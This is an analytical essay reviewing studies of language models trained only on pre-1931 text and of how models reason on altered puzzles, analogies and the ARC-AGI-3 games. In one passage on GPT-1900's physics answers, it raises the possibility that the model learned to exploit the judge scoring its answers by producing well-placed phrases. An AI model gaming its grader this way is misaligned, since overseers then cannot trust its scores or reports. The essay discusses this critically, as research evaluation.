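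A harder test was whether a model trained on almost no text about digital computers could learn to program. Levine and colleagues put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem in HumanEval, a standard programming test. The historical models improved slowly with more training but solved far fewer problems than modern models of the same design, whose training data included code from the web. Every correct program from the historical models was a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

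In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. The evidence is weak, since a one-character change is easy to hit upon in 100 attempts. Ciphers that shift letters are also ancient, so the task only required applying an old concept in unfamiliar notation.

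Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text for an even better one. The GPT-3-level model does not seem to have appeared by early October. At the end of May, talkie's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed only the 13-billion-parameter collection. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie as one of the largest historical models.

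### How capable the models are

A strange answer from a historical model is informative only if the model can reason at all. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tests this and introduces TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. It compares TypewriterLM with talkie and two smaller models: GPT-1900, which Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900, and the model described in *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), which was trained on text from 1800 to 1875.

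ARC has an easy and a challenging set of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each. For the last column, Luo and colleagues removed topics that needed later knowledge and had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the remaining scenes in older prose. For example, baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

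| Model | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, challenging | HellaSwag | HellaSwag, older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule (to 1875) | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% | |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM (to 1913) | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| talkie (to 1930) | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
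| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

Removing the later topics hardly changed any score. Rewriting the scenes in older prose lowered the modern models' scores by 7 and 12 points and raised those of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM by about 4. TypewriterLM trailed GPT-2 XL by almost 13 points on the original scenes and by about one on the rewritten ones. Much of what looks like weak reasoning in a historical model can therefore come from unfamiliar wording in the question.

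Wording does not explain all of the results. TimeCapsule scored no better than chance on HellaSwag and the challenging science questions, and GPT-1900 also scored at chance on the science questions. These results matter for the more striking claims about the two models.

### Physics with the concepts of 1900

Hla questioned GPT-1900 about physics that nobody had worked out by 1900. The name of a released version suggests that the model was trained on about 22 billion tokens, less than a tenth of talkie's text. Hla then trained it further on physics texts. According to Luo and colleagues, its conversational training used answers that a modern language model had written freely.

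GPT-1900 favoured the concepts of classical physics over the ones that later proved correct, and the preference grew stronger after it was trained on extra physics texts. If the model had simply understood too little physics, the extra texts should have helped. The stronger preference is what one would expect if the model learned its concepts from the text and relied on them, but word association would also explain it, because the extra texts made the classical terms more frequent.

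GPT-1900's explanation of why gravity bends light is more revealing, because it said that gravity pulls on the medium light travels through. Nineteenth-century physicists called this medium the ether and inferred it largely by analogy. Sound is a wave in air and ripples are waves in water, so they reasoned that light, which also behaves like a wave, needs a medium too. The ether is an entailment of that comparison, just as prevention is an entailment of calling crime a virus.

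GPT-1900 had apparently learned the entailment and used it to explain an effect that astronomers first measured in 1919. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, gravity curves space and time, and light needs no medium. The model's answer would have been reasonable from a physicist in 1900. Its error follows from the analogy, much as people who pictured electricity as water made predictable errors about parallel resistors.

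GPT-1900 also compared particles to steam engines and rivers. The river comparison is weak evidence of a historical outlook, since modern models readily compare time to a river. Steam engines are more distinctive of the period. But a comparison in a model's explanation may play no part in its reasoning, and nobody has shown that GPT-1900 drew a conclusion about particles from how a steam engine works.

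One of Hla's own doubts about the results is that the model may have been parroting its training text. This is plausible even for the light question, because Isaac Newton asked in *Opticks* (1704) whether bodies act on light at a distance and bend its rays, and later writers speculated at length about gravity and the ether. A model could assemble a good-sounding answer from such passages without reasoning from one idea to the other.

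Hla also questions whether the model learned to exploit the judge that scored its answers. A judge that checks for signs of the right theory can score a well-placed phrase as highly as an argument, and training on those scores would then teach the model to produce such phrases. Although Luo and colleagues tested the version without the extra training, its chance-level result on school science makes both doubts more serious. It would be surprising if a model that could not answer those questions had a sound grasp of gravity.

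A partial check would be to ask the model what else follows from its explanation. If light bends because gravity pulls on a medium, the medium should also be thicker or faster-moving near a heavy body, which should affect light in other ways. A model that has the ether as a working concept should answer many such questions consistently, while one that has only the phrases should contradict itself.

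### The computer as a diseased lung

The best-known comparison from a historical model comes from TimeCapsule. According to Grigorian and Yaghoobian, it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung" (an abnormally enlarged one). They explain the answer as a chain of associations. In 1875, computation appeared mostly in actuarial tables and medical statistics, so "computer" led to calculation, then to statistics of life and death, and then to diseased lungs. They call this "ontological repair", in which the model rebuilds an impossible concept from the ones it has.

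The model's words do not support such an elaborate reading. Its output for "computer" was "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus", which reads like the continuation of a medical report and doesn't compare a computer to anything. The training text included 10,121 medical documents, about 7% of the total, so a model whose output had strayed from the prompt could easily start producing medical text. GPT-5.1's output for the same word was a remark about a computer running slowly, which suggests that both models were continuing a sentence rather than defining a term.

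Grigorian and Yaghoobian did not test any link in the chain. They could have replaced "computer" with an invented word and counted how often the model mentioned lungs. They could also have checked whether "computer" made words about mortality statistics more likely than "carpenter" did. Without such tests, the chain is a reader's interpretation, and a reader could build a similar one for almost any output. TimeCapsule's chance-level scores make it unlikely that the model made what the paper calls a "logically constrained inference".

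The other two examples are no clearer. For "internet", the model wrote about the sea and its great enemy. For "airplane", it produced broken text about an air pump and something useless in open air. Grigorian and Yaghoobian read this as a failed pneumatic experiment.

They also looked for concepts from the period in the model's embeddings of single words. They drew a line from "nature" to "factory" and measured how far along it "time" lay. The score was 14.15 in TimeCapsule and 6.67 in BERT, a modern model, so they report that the association is 2.1 times as strong in TimeCapsule. Testing for this association makes sense, since factories changed how people kept time. But scores this large depend on the lengths of the vectors, which differ between models for reasons unrelated to meaning, so the ratio of the scores does not compare the strength of the two associations.

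A map of 50 terms related to civilisation and empire placed "progress" near "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary" in TimeCapsule and near "improvement", "invention" and "machine" in BERT. The TimeCapsule result fits what historians would expect of British text from the period. It is evidence that the model represents an association from that time, though a flat map can distort distances, as the drawing of metaphors for time did. It does not show what conclusions the model would produce about a policy or an event.

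### Many outlooks in one model

A cutoff date limits how recent a model's concepts can be, but it doesn't give the model the outlook of someone living on that date. TypewriterLM was trained on text spanning more than two centuries, and when Luo and colleagues asked it to define words, some answers reflected the railway age and others an earlier period. It defined "gear" by reference to locomotives and "wheel" as a disk revolved by a locomotive, but "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. Its definition of "matches" had nothing to do with lighting a fire.

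The definition of "wheel" is wrong, since wheels are thousands of years older than locomotives, and the error appears to reflect how often the text discussed railways. Luo and colleagues treat these answers as preliminary because they asked about only nine words and a different prompt might produce other senses.

talkie's picture of the future has the same mixture. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports its forecast for 2026, in which railways cross Europe and steamships connect London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five, so the answer draws on an older picture than the cutoff would suggest.

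In the same tests, talkie judged a second world war unlikely. But according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, talkie told another user that a world war would begin in 1936. A reader who saw only one of these answers could take it for what people expected in 1930. Futurism also quotes David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, as saying that the model cannot work out its own cutoff date.

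Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Chronologic* with 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a theosophical magazine of 1903. Some questions ask for a missing phrase or sentence, some for a new passage that fits the context, and others for facts or inferences. Nearly all the correct answers come from texts of the period.

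One version of the test compared the probability each model assigned to a real answer with the probability it assigned to false or anachronistic ones. The table shows how often the real answer had the highest probability.

| Model | Missing text | New passages | Facts and inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before post-training | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie, after post-training | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
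| talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Before post-training, talkie scored higher than its twin in every category, and the training text was the only intended difference between them. The large lead on missing text partly reflects style, because a model trained on the web may assign a higher probability to a modern-sounding answer regardless of its meaning. The ten-point lead on facts and inferences is better evidence that talkie had learned what people of the period wrote about the world.

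The ranking reversed when the models had to write their own answers. talkie scored 32.9 out of 100 on new passages, while GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4. Even in style, talkie's passages seemed to date from about 13 years later than the question asked for, compared with four years later for GPT-6 Astra's. Underwood and colleagues point out that training on old text does not guarantee that a model will distinguish the decades within it.

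The result for modern models complicates the case for historical ones. GPT-5.4 lost between 6 and 14 points when the researchers gave it the wrong contexts, so it was using the period and social position it had been given. A modern model can evidently adopt much of an older vocabulary on request, but it also exaggerates the differences, with too many "thees" and "thous" and women who are too pious. This suggests that the model works from a modern description of the past rather than being limited to the past's concepts.

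The model talkie also has no settled identity of its own. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen changed the activity of single neurons and asked the model who it was. Its answers included an Egyptian cleanser of sins and Rebellion personified. The collection is weighted towards surprising answers, so it does not show how common they are.

### Conversations with a model from 1930

Yakura and colleagues tested whether contact with talkie, a model trained on old text, would weaken the belief that earlier generations were kinder and more honest. Surveys find that people tend to believe this, even though people's ratings of their own time have stayed fairly stable. The researchers randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talkie or GPT-5.5.

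Each participant talked to the model and then predicted how it would complete sentences about moral questions. One sentence was about a married woman who takes a paid job even though her husband can support the household. Participants guessed whether the model would call this good, bad or neither, and why. They received feedback and could try three times.

Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being good. In the talkie group, the rating for today minus the rating for the past went from −0.80 to 0.07, so the belief in decline disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 group, it went only from −0.61 to −0.54. The whole change came from lower ratings of the past.

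The experiment shows that talkie's answers can change what people think of the past, but it is much weaker evidence about how talkie reasons. For each sentence, the researchers sampled many completions, discarded those that were incoherent or hard to guess, and then prioritized the position the model took most often. Participants therefore saw a more coherent and consistent set of opinions than the model normally produces. They also knew which model had learned from old text, and that description alone could have influenced them.

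Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in much more than their cutoff dates, and say that no available model differs in its cutoff alone. The web-trained twin of talkie would be a much closer match to talkie than GPT-5.5 is, although the version that Underwood and colleagues tested had no conversational training. Asking both twins the moral questions, without human participants, would also directly test whether the training text changed the model's judgements.

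### Scanning errors, leaks and modern teachers

Small size and poor text can make a historical model fail at problems even when its concepts are adequate to solve them. Nobody published digital text in 1930, so software has to transcribe scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary software transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software transcribes pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

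The surviving text is also a narrow sample. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text, and parliamentary and legal records make up 37% of TimeCapsule's training documents. A model trained on such a collection may lack a concept that was common in 1913 because few people wrote about it in books.

Leaks can produce the opposite error, in which a model succeeds with concepts it should not have. An earlier version of talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the released version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaked text could therefore have contributed to any of its forecasts of war that come true.

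Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues, which often date a journal or series by its first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. A statement about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 probably came from a government series on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model's answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably came from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

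Such leaks seem to be rare. After its larger round of conversational training, TypewriterLM correctly recalled 6.2% of events from before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. By a more lenient standard, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The test covers only events, so it would miss values or habits of explanation from after the cutoff, which are harder to recognise.

Modern concepts can also enter a model through post-training. Levine and colleagues first used examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach talkie to converse. They then trained it on the preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finally on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes the model anachronistically. After this kind of training, a smaller version of talkie began to answer in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

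The table in *Chronologic* shows that talkie's accuracy on facts and inferences fell from 44.0% to 25.1% after post-training, although both versions were trained on the same pre-1931 text. An odd answer from the conversational version may therefore come from its modern post-training rather than from the historical text.

TypewriterLM's builders were more careful, accepting an answer for training only if its words, apart from common function words such as "the" and "this", appeared in a passage from before 1913. Claude still wrote the first 1,000 questions and modern models helped select the examples, so some modern influence remains. When studying reasoning, it is safest to also test the version without post-training, even though it is harder to question.

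### Hassabis's relativity test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The right answer is known, and the model could not have copied it if no later text had leaked into its training data. Success would be strong evidence that a model can go beyond the concepts in its training text. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that current systems lack a mechanism for doing this.

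No existing model is suitable for the test. talkie's training text runs to 1930 and includes many accounts of relativity. GPT-1900's text stops too early, before Einstein's first paper on relativity in 1905. TypewriterLM's cutoff of 1913 is nearly right, but its known leak comes from later volumes of long-running series. These series could include scientific journals, where relativity would appear, and a single leaked article could spoil the result.

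Language is also an obstacle. Einstein and most of the physicists he drew on wrote in German, and the mathematics he needed for curved space appeared mainly in German, French and Italian. talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English. A model trained on the same texts would lack much of what Einstein had read, so its failure would be weak evidence about its ability to invent a concept.

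The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity and had proposed that someone in a closed room could not tell gravity from acceleration, so a model would be completing a theory of general relativity that he had already partly developed. A cutoff of 1904, before he had published either idea, would require more invention.

Researchers who know the answer could also help the model through the facts they choose to put in the prompt. Describing a person falling in a lift, for example, would give away a central idea. A judge that rewards partial resemblance could then count a lucky phrase as a discovery, the danger Hla saw in his own experiment. To reduce this danger, researchers could give the model a large set of the period's open problems, fix the number of attempts in advance and mix promising clues with irrelevant ones.

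A model's failure to find general relativity would be hard to interpret even with perfect data, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 had the same concepts available and did not find it either.

### Old concepts or weak reasoning

Smaller questions can be a better test of the two explanations than a great discovery. The bending of light is a good example because the old and new theories predict different amounts. If light behaves like a fast particle under Newton's law of gravity, a ray that grazes the Sun bends by 2*GM*/(*c*²*R*), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. This is about 0.87 arcseconds. General relativity predicts twice as much, about 1.75 arcseconds.

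A model that reasons well with old concepts should reach 0.87, as Einstein nearly did in 1911 before he had the full theory, while one that reasons badly should give scattered answers or fail at the arithmetic. Consistent answers of 0.87 would be evidence that the model's concepts limit it. A vague sentence about the ether would be weaker evidence, because poor ability could explain it much more easily.

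Researchers also need an equally difficult problem that the old concepts can solve, such as the orbit of a comet. If the model fails there too, they can't attribute its failure with light to its vocabulary. They could then explain the missing concept in the prompt, in period prose, and ask again. The explanation should help a model that lacked only the concept much more than one that reasons poorly.

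The web-trained twin is a useful comparison, but its training text was cleaner as well as containing newer concepts. A fairer twin would learn from modern text with a similar mix of books, newspapers and law reports, and with scanning errors added at the same rate as in the historical text. Any remaining difference between the twins could then come only from what people wrote and the language they used.

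By these standards, GPT-1900's preference for classical physics is the most promising result so far, because its errors lean in the direction one would expect from its training text. We can't use the Python results to tell the explanations apart, since the modern models had seen code and the historical ones had not. TimeCapsule's lung example is most likely a case of weak reasoning alone. A better subject would be talkie, which is more capable than either model. It and its twin could be tested with questions about discoveries made after 1930, provided both can do the arithmetic involved.

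## Reasoning on altered and unfamiliar problems

A historical model may get a problem wrong because its training text lacked the right concept, as when GPT-1900 explained the bending of light with the ether. Modern models have far more concepts to draw on, but they may still get a problem wrong because it resembles a different one that appeared many times in their training text. Researchers study this by changing one condition of a well-known task, or by setting problems that had no published answer when the model was trained.

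### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks that language models did well, while keeping the general method for each task the same. Their simplest task was adding two-digit numbers. Everyday arithmetic uses base 10, in which ten ones make one unit of the next column, whereas base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8 and needs just nine ones. The table works through an invented example, 36 + 47.

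| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the right-hand digits | 6 + 7 is thirteen | 6 + 7 is thirteen |
| Split the result | One ten and 3 left over | One nine and 4 left over |
| Write and carry | Write 3, carry 1 | Write 4, carry 1 |
| Add the left-hand digits | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 |
| Answer | 83 | 84 |

When a prompt asks for a sum in base 9, a model that has learned how carrying works needs to change only one step, but a model that has mostly learned base-10 sums will tend to give the base-10 answer, 83.

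A model could also answer 83 because it did not understand the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a much easier question about the same rule, such as which number comes after 38. In base 9 the answer is 40. A model that gets this right and still adds in base 10 has understood the rule but failed to apply it to addition.

The other tasks followed the same plan. Models had to run programs in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and place guitar chords on a retuned instrument. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially lower than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

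These models are now three years old, so their scores are outdated, but the design is still useful. A default such as base 10 works much like a framing, since writers assume it so often that they rarely mention it. The kind of error is better evidence than the score of whether the default misled the model. If most of the wrong answers would be correct in base 10, the model is following the default. A lower score in base 9 does not prove this, because someone who has only practised base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, many of them ordinary slips.

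### Reasoning models and altered puzzles

Reasoning models' long chains of steps sometimes lead them back to the familiar version of a problem, although those steps ought to help them detect that it has changed.

In a puzzle about rabbits, every mature pair produces another pair each month, and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made the first pair permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. A model that answered without long reasoning got it right. In another prompt, the researchers stated explicitly that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typing error and used the Tower of Hanoi solution.

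The full test has 84 mathematics problems with an added condition and 80 altered puzzles. To separate misreading from habit, the researchers had a language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer reflected the new condition, then calculated accuracy only for the answers that did. On altered problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was right 49% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, was right 59% of the time. With margins of error of about seven and eight points, the results overlap. A second set of problems gave a similar gap, also with overlapping margins. This is only weak evidence that training a model to reason makes it more rigid. It is more telling that both models got around half of the problems wrong even when their answers apparently reflected the new condition, although some of those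 errors must be ordinary mistakes in hard mathematics.

Jang and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a model's reasoning followed the familiar solution. They embedded each paragraph of the reasoning and compared it with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Their contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. (Elsewhere, contamination means test material in the training data.) Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell steeply. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on.

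This measure is more informative than accuracy because it shows where the model returned to the old solution. But it can mislead, since a model that recalls the usual method in order to reject it will produce paragraphs that resemble the original solution.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses "unpuzzles", famous puzzles with a small edit that makes the answer obvious. One alters a puzzle about 100 closed lockers so that solving it no longer requires working out how often each door changes state. Contributors were told to check that large models still gave the original answer or used the original solution. Failure rates on puzzles selected this way will exaggerate how often models fail on altered puzzles in general.

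Errors on altered problems do not necessarily show that models match patterns rather than reason, as *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) suggests they may, because people also get stuck on familiar methods. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins reported that people who had practised one way of measuring out water with three jars kept using it on problems with a much simpler solution. Someone who reads about infertile rabbits in a mathematics test might also suspect a misprint, and a model trained to be helpful may have learned to correct what look like users' mistakes. This explanation is less convincing for the Tower of Hanoi prompt, which explicitly ruled out the familiar reading.

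In both studies, a familiar framing misled models because the altered problem still looked like the original, for which the same framing would have led directly to the right answer. The examples come from models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be much less easily misled.

### The dispute over analogy

Analogy problems test whether a model can carry a relation from one case to another. This is closer to what a conceptual metaphor requires than the ability to drop a familiar solution, which altered puzzles test. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy problems but did less well at comparing stories. In one type of problem, the solver sees *abcd* change to *abce* and has to change *ijkl* in the same way. The answer is *ijkm*, because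 the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

Web text often contains the alphabet in its usual order, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar letter sequences. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this with shuffled alphabets, which they printed in the prompt. If *k* and *m* trade places, for example, part of the alphabet runs *i j m l k n*. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, then *ijml* should change to *ijmk*, because *k* now follows *l*. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer *ijmm*. People did nearly as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, while the accuracy of the GPT models fell sharply.

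Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled problems require more than analogy. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to keep track of positions in a list, which language models of that time did badly. When the researchers let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the problems about as well as people did.

The reply is persuasive on one point, that the model had found the relation. The code could count positions, but the model still had to work out that the last letter moves one place along. Lewis and Mitchell were also right that the skill was fragile, because people solved the problems without a computer. The two groups were partly measuring different abilities. Base 9 arithmetic raises the same difficulty, since a model can get a wrong answer by failing to apply the rule or by adding incorrectly.

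Both sides tested models that are now old. Current models often write long chains of reasoning or run code, so they should have less difficulty with a shuffled alphabet. The problem also supplies both halves of the comparison, but someone using an analogy to solve a research problem usually has to find the other half alone, possibly in a distant subject. Newer models have had mixed results on this harder skill.

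### AInstein and solutions from other subjects

An early version of *AInstein* proposed restating landmark discoveries as puzzles, without the technical terms of their field, to see whether models could solve them. Its abstract gives no results. The full study (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used recent machine-learning papers instead. A language model turned the abstracts of 1,214 papers from the 2025 ICLR conference into problem statements that left out the solutions. Other models then proposed solutions without looking anything up, and revised them after criticism from a second model.

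A language model judged each proposal on two measures. The success rate is the share of proposals it rated feasible and complete, and the rediscovery rate is the share that also matched the published solution. The ranges below cover three choices of critic.

| Model writing the proposal | Success | Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70–74% | 17–19% |
| Qwen-235B | 39–44% | 7–8% |
| Mistral-24B | 31–35% | 6–7% |

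Mishra and colleagues take the gap between the two columns as evidence of real problem-solving, because a model reciting the papers would have matched them more often. The gap is evidence against memorised answers, but it does not show that the proposals would work, since nobody built or tested them. In a separate blind comparison, 20 researchers judged the models' proposals better than the published ones at solving the stated problem in 73.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. However, the researchers agreed with one another only weakly, and least of all on this question.

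Some examples from the study are more relevant to borrowed framings. In one, the problem was to store hierarchical data in an associative memory, and two language models independently arrived at the published idea of using hyperbolic geometry. Another concerned the reliability of predictions from graph networks. The published solution drew on models of spiking brain cells, while the language models proposed sound but conventional statistical methods.

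The third problem was to speed up an AI agent that carries out steps one after another. The published solution borrowed from the design of computer processors, which predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. The models suggested saving earlier results and compiling the code more efficiently. Both might help, but unlike the published solution, neither changes the order of the work.

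Mishra and colleagues conclude that models have learned methods and the subjects where people normally use them, but not the connections between subjects. This would be an important limit if it held generally, because conceptual metaphors are connections of this kind. Their evidence is weaker than this claim. The clearest cases are two examples, and a low rediscovery rate is weak evidence about analogies when a problem has many possible solutions. They also didn't test people on rediscovery, and most researchers given the same one-paragraph problem would probably not have thought of processors either.

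A later result from mathematics suggests the opposite. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model solved number 1196 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model used Markov chains, which describe processes that move at random from state to state. The mathematician Terence Tao commented that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between Markov processes and the "anatomy of integers", the study of how whole numbers break down into factors. Formal checking was still under way when the article was written. If the account is right, the model found a connection that specialists had missed for years, so failure to find such connections cannot be a fixed limit of language models, though how often they succeed is unknown.

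### Zahavy's argument about new hypotheses

Connecting two existing subjects still uses existing concepts. Zahavy argues that language models cannot take the further step of forming a new explanatory hypothesis. He distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

| Inference | What it does | How well Zahavy thinks current AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Finds a general rule in many examples | Very well |
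| Deduction | Derives what follows from given premises | Well, and improving fast |
| Abduction | Proposes an explanation for a surprising observation | It lacks the mechanism |

His case study is general relativity. He argues that induction could not have produced it, because the data left almost nothing to explain. Newton's theory fitted nearly every observation, and experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce.

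Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because the theory's principles are the premises that deduction would have to start from. In Zahavy's account, Einstein found the central principle, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, by imagining that someone falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity. Language models have only descriptions of falling, so Zahavy concludes that they are "structurally incapable" of this step. He thinks they might derive the rest of the theory if given the principles, and that AI systems able to experiment in a realistic simulated world might eventually find the principles too.

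Astronomers borrowed a framing when they proposed the planet Vulcan. They had found Neptune in 1846 by assuming that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and they used the same explanation for Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. A model trained on the astronomy of the period would probably have repeated the mistake.

Zahavy's classification is less convincing on analogy. Einstein wanted a field theory of gravity partly because James Clerk Maxwell's field theory had worked so well for electricity and magnetism. Zahavy calls the imitation of Maxwell's equations a deduction, which he therefore thinks a language model can do. But those equations don't imply that gravity behaves like electromagnetism. Someone has to guess that the comparison will hold, which looks much more like abduction. If models can make such a guess, they already have part of the ability that he says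 they lack.

He also relies on one discovery, and on Einstein's own account of how he thought. Even if Einstein needed the bodily sense of falling, someone else might reach the principle another way. One possible way is through text, which has many descriptions of people falling, floating and riding in lifts.

Zahavy points out that Einstein chose his own problem, since physicists generally saw no crisis in Newton's theory. Current practice gives this part of the argument some support. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) surveys information theory research in which AI played a part, and in every case people had formulated or selected the main question. The survey describes this as a feature of its sample, not a limit on what AI can do, and notes that authors may not want to disclose that an AI thought of their question.

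Zahavy accepts that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, require an abductive leap, but he thinks they leave out experimenting with a world. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first set of these puzzles and 90.4% on the second in July 2026. By his standard, then, current models can infer an explanation from very little data. The third set also requires the solver to experiment.

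### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games made for the test. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. A model's score on each level is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1, where *h* is the number of actions a capable human needed and *a* is the number the model used. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 earns 1%. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that a model solved 60% of the games.

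For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize studied how the two earlier models failed, using 160 replays and reasoning records. Coding agents did the first analysis, and a person checked the findings. The models repeatedly mistook the new games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. "The central object might be the ball," it wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

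ARC Prize says that these analogies "hijacked action selection". The models built a theory of the whole game from a slight visual resemblance and used their moves to test it. This is the most direct evidence so far that a familiar framing can mislead a modern model on a new problem, because the analogy appeared in the models' actions as well as their words.

This evidence has gaps. ARC Prize more often found a different failure, in which a model saw what an action did but never worked out the rule behind it. No model played a version of the game without the misleading resemblance, so a model that never thought of Breakout might also have failed. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a special test mode designed to make it describe how it was interpreting the game, which could have prompted comparisons with known games that it would not otherwise have made.

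Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Official score | Score with the developer's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The 62.7% in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* comes from the Standard harness, software that connects every model to the games in the same way and lets the model choose notes to carry forward. The 99.9% comes from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With this second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

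Memory has a large effect on these scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, while OpenAI's own run kept it and reached 38.3%. The title of the company's post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), claims a threefold gain, but 38.3% is about five times 7.8%, so the two scores may not cover the same games. A model that loses its earlier reasoning may compare a game to Tetris on one move and Pong on the next simply because it cannot remember ruling them out. Some of the apparent influence of familiar framings could therefore come from missing memory.

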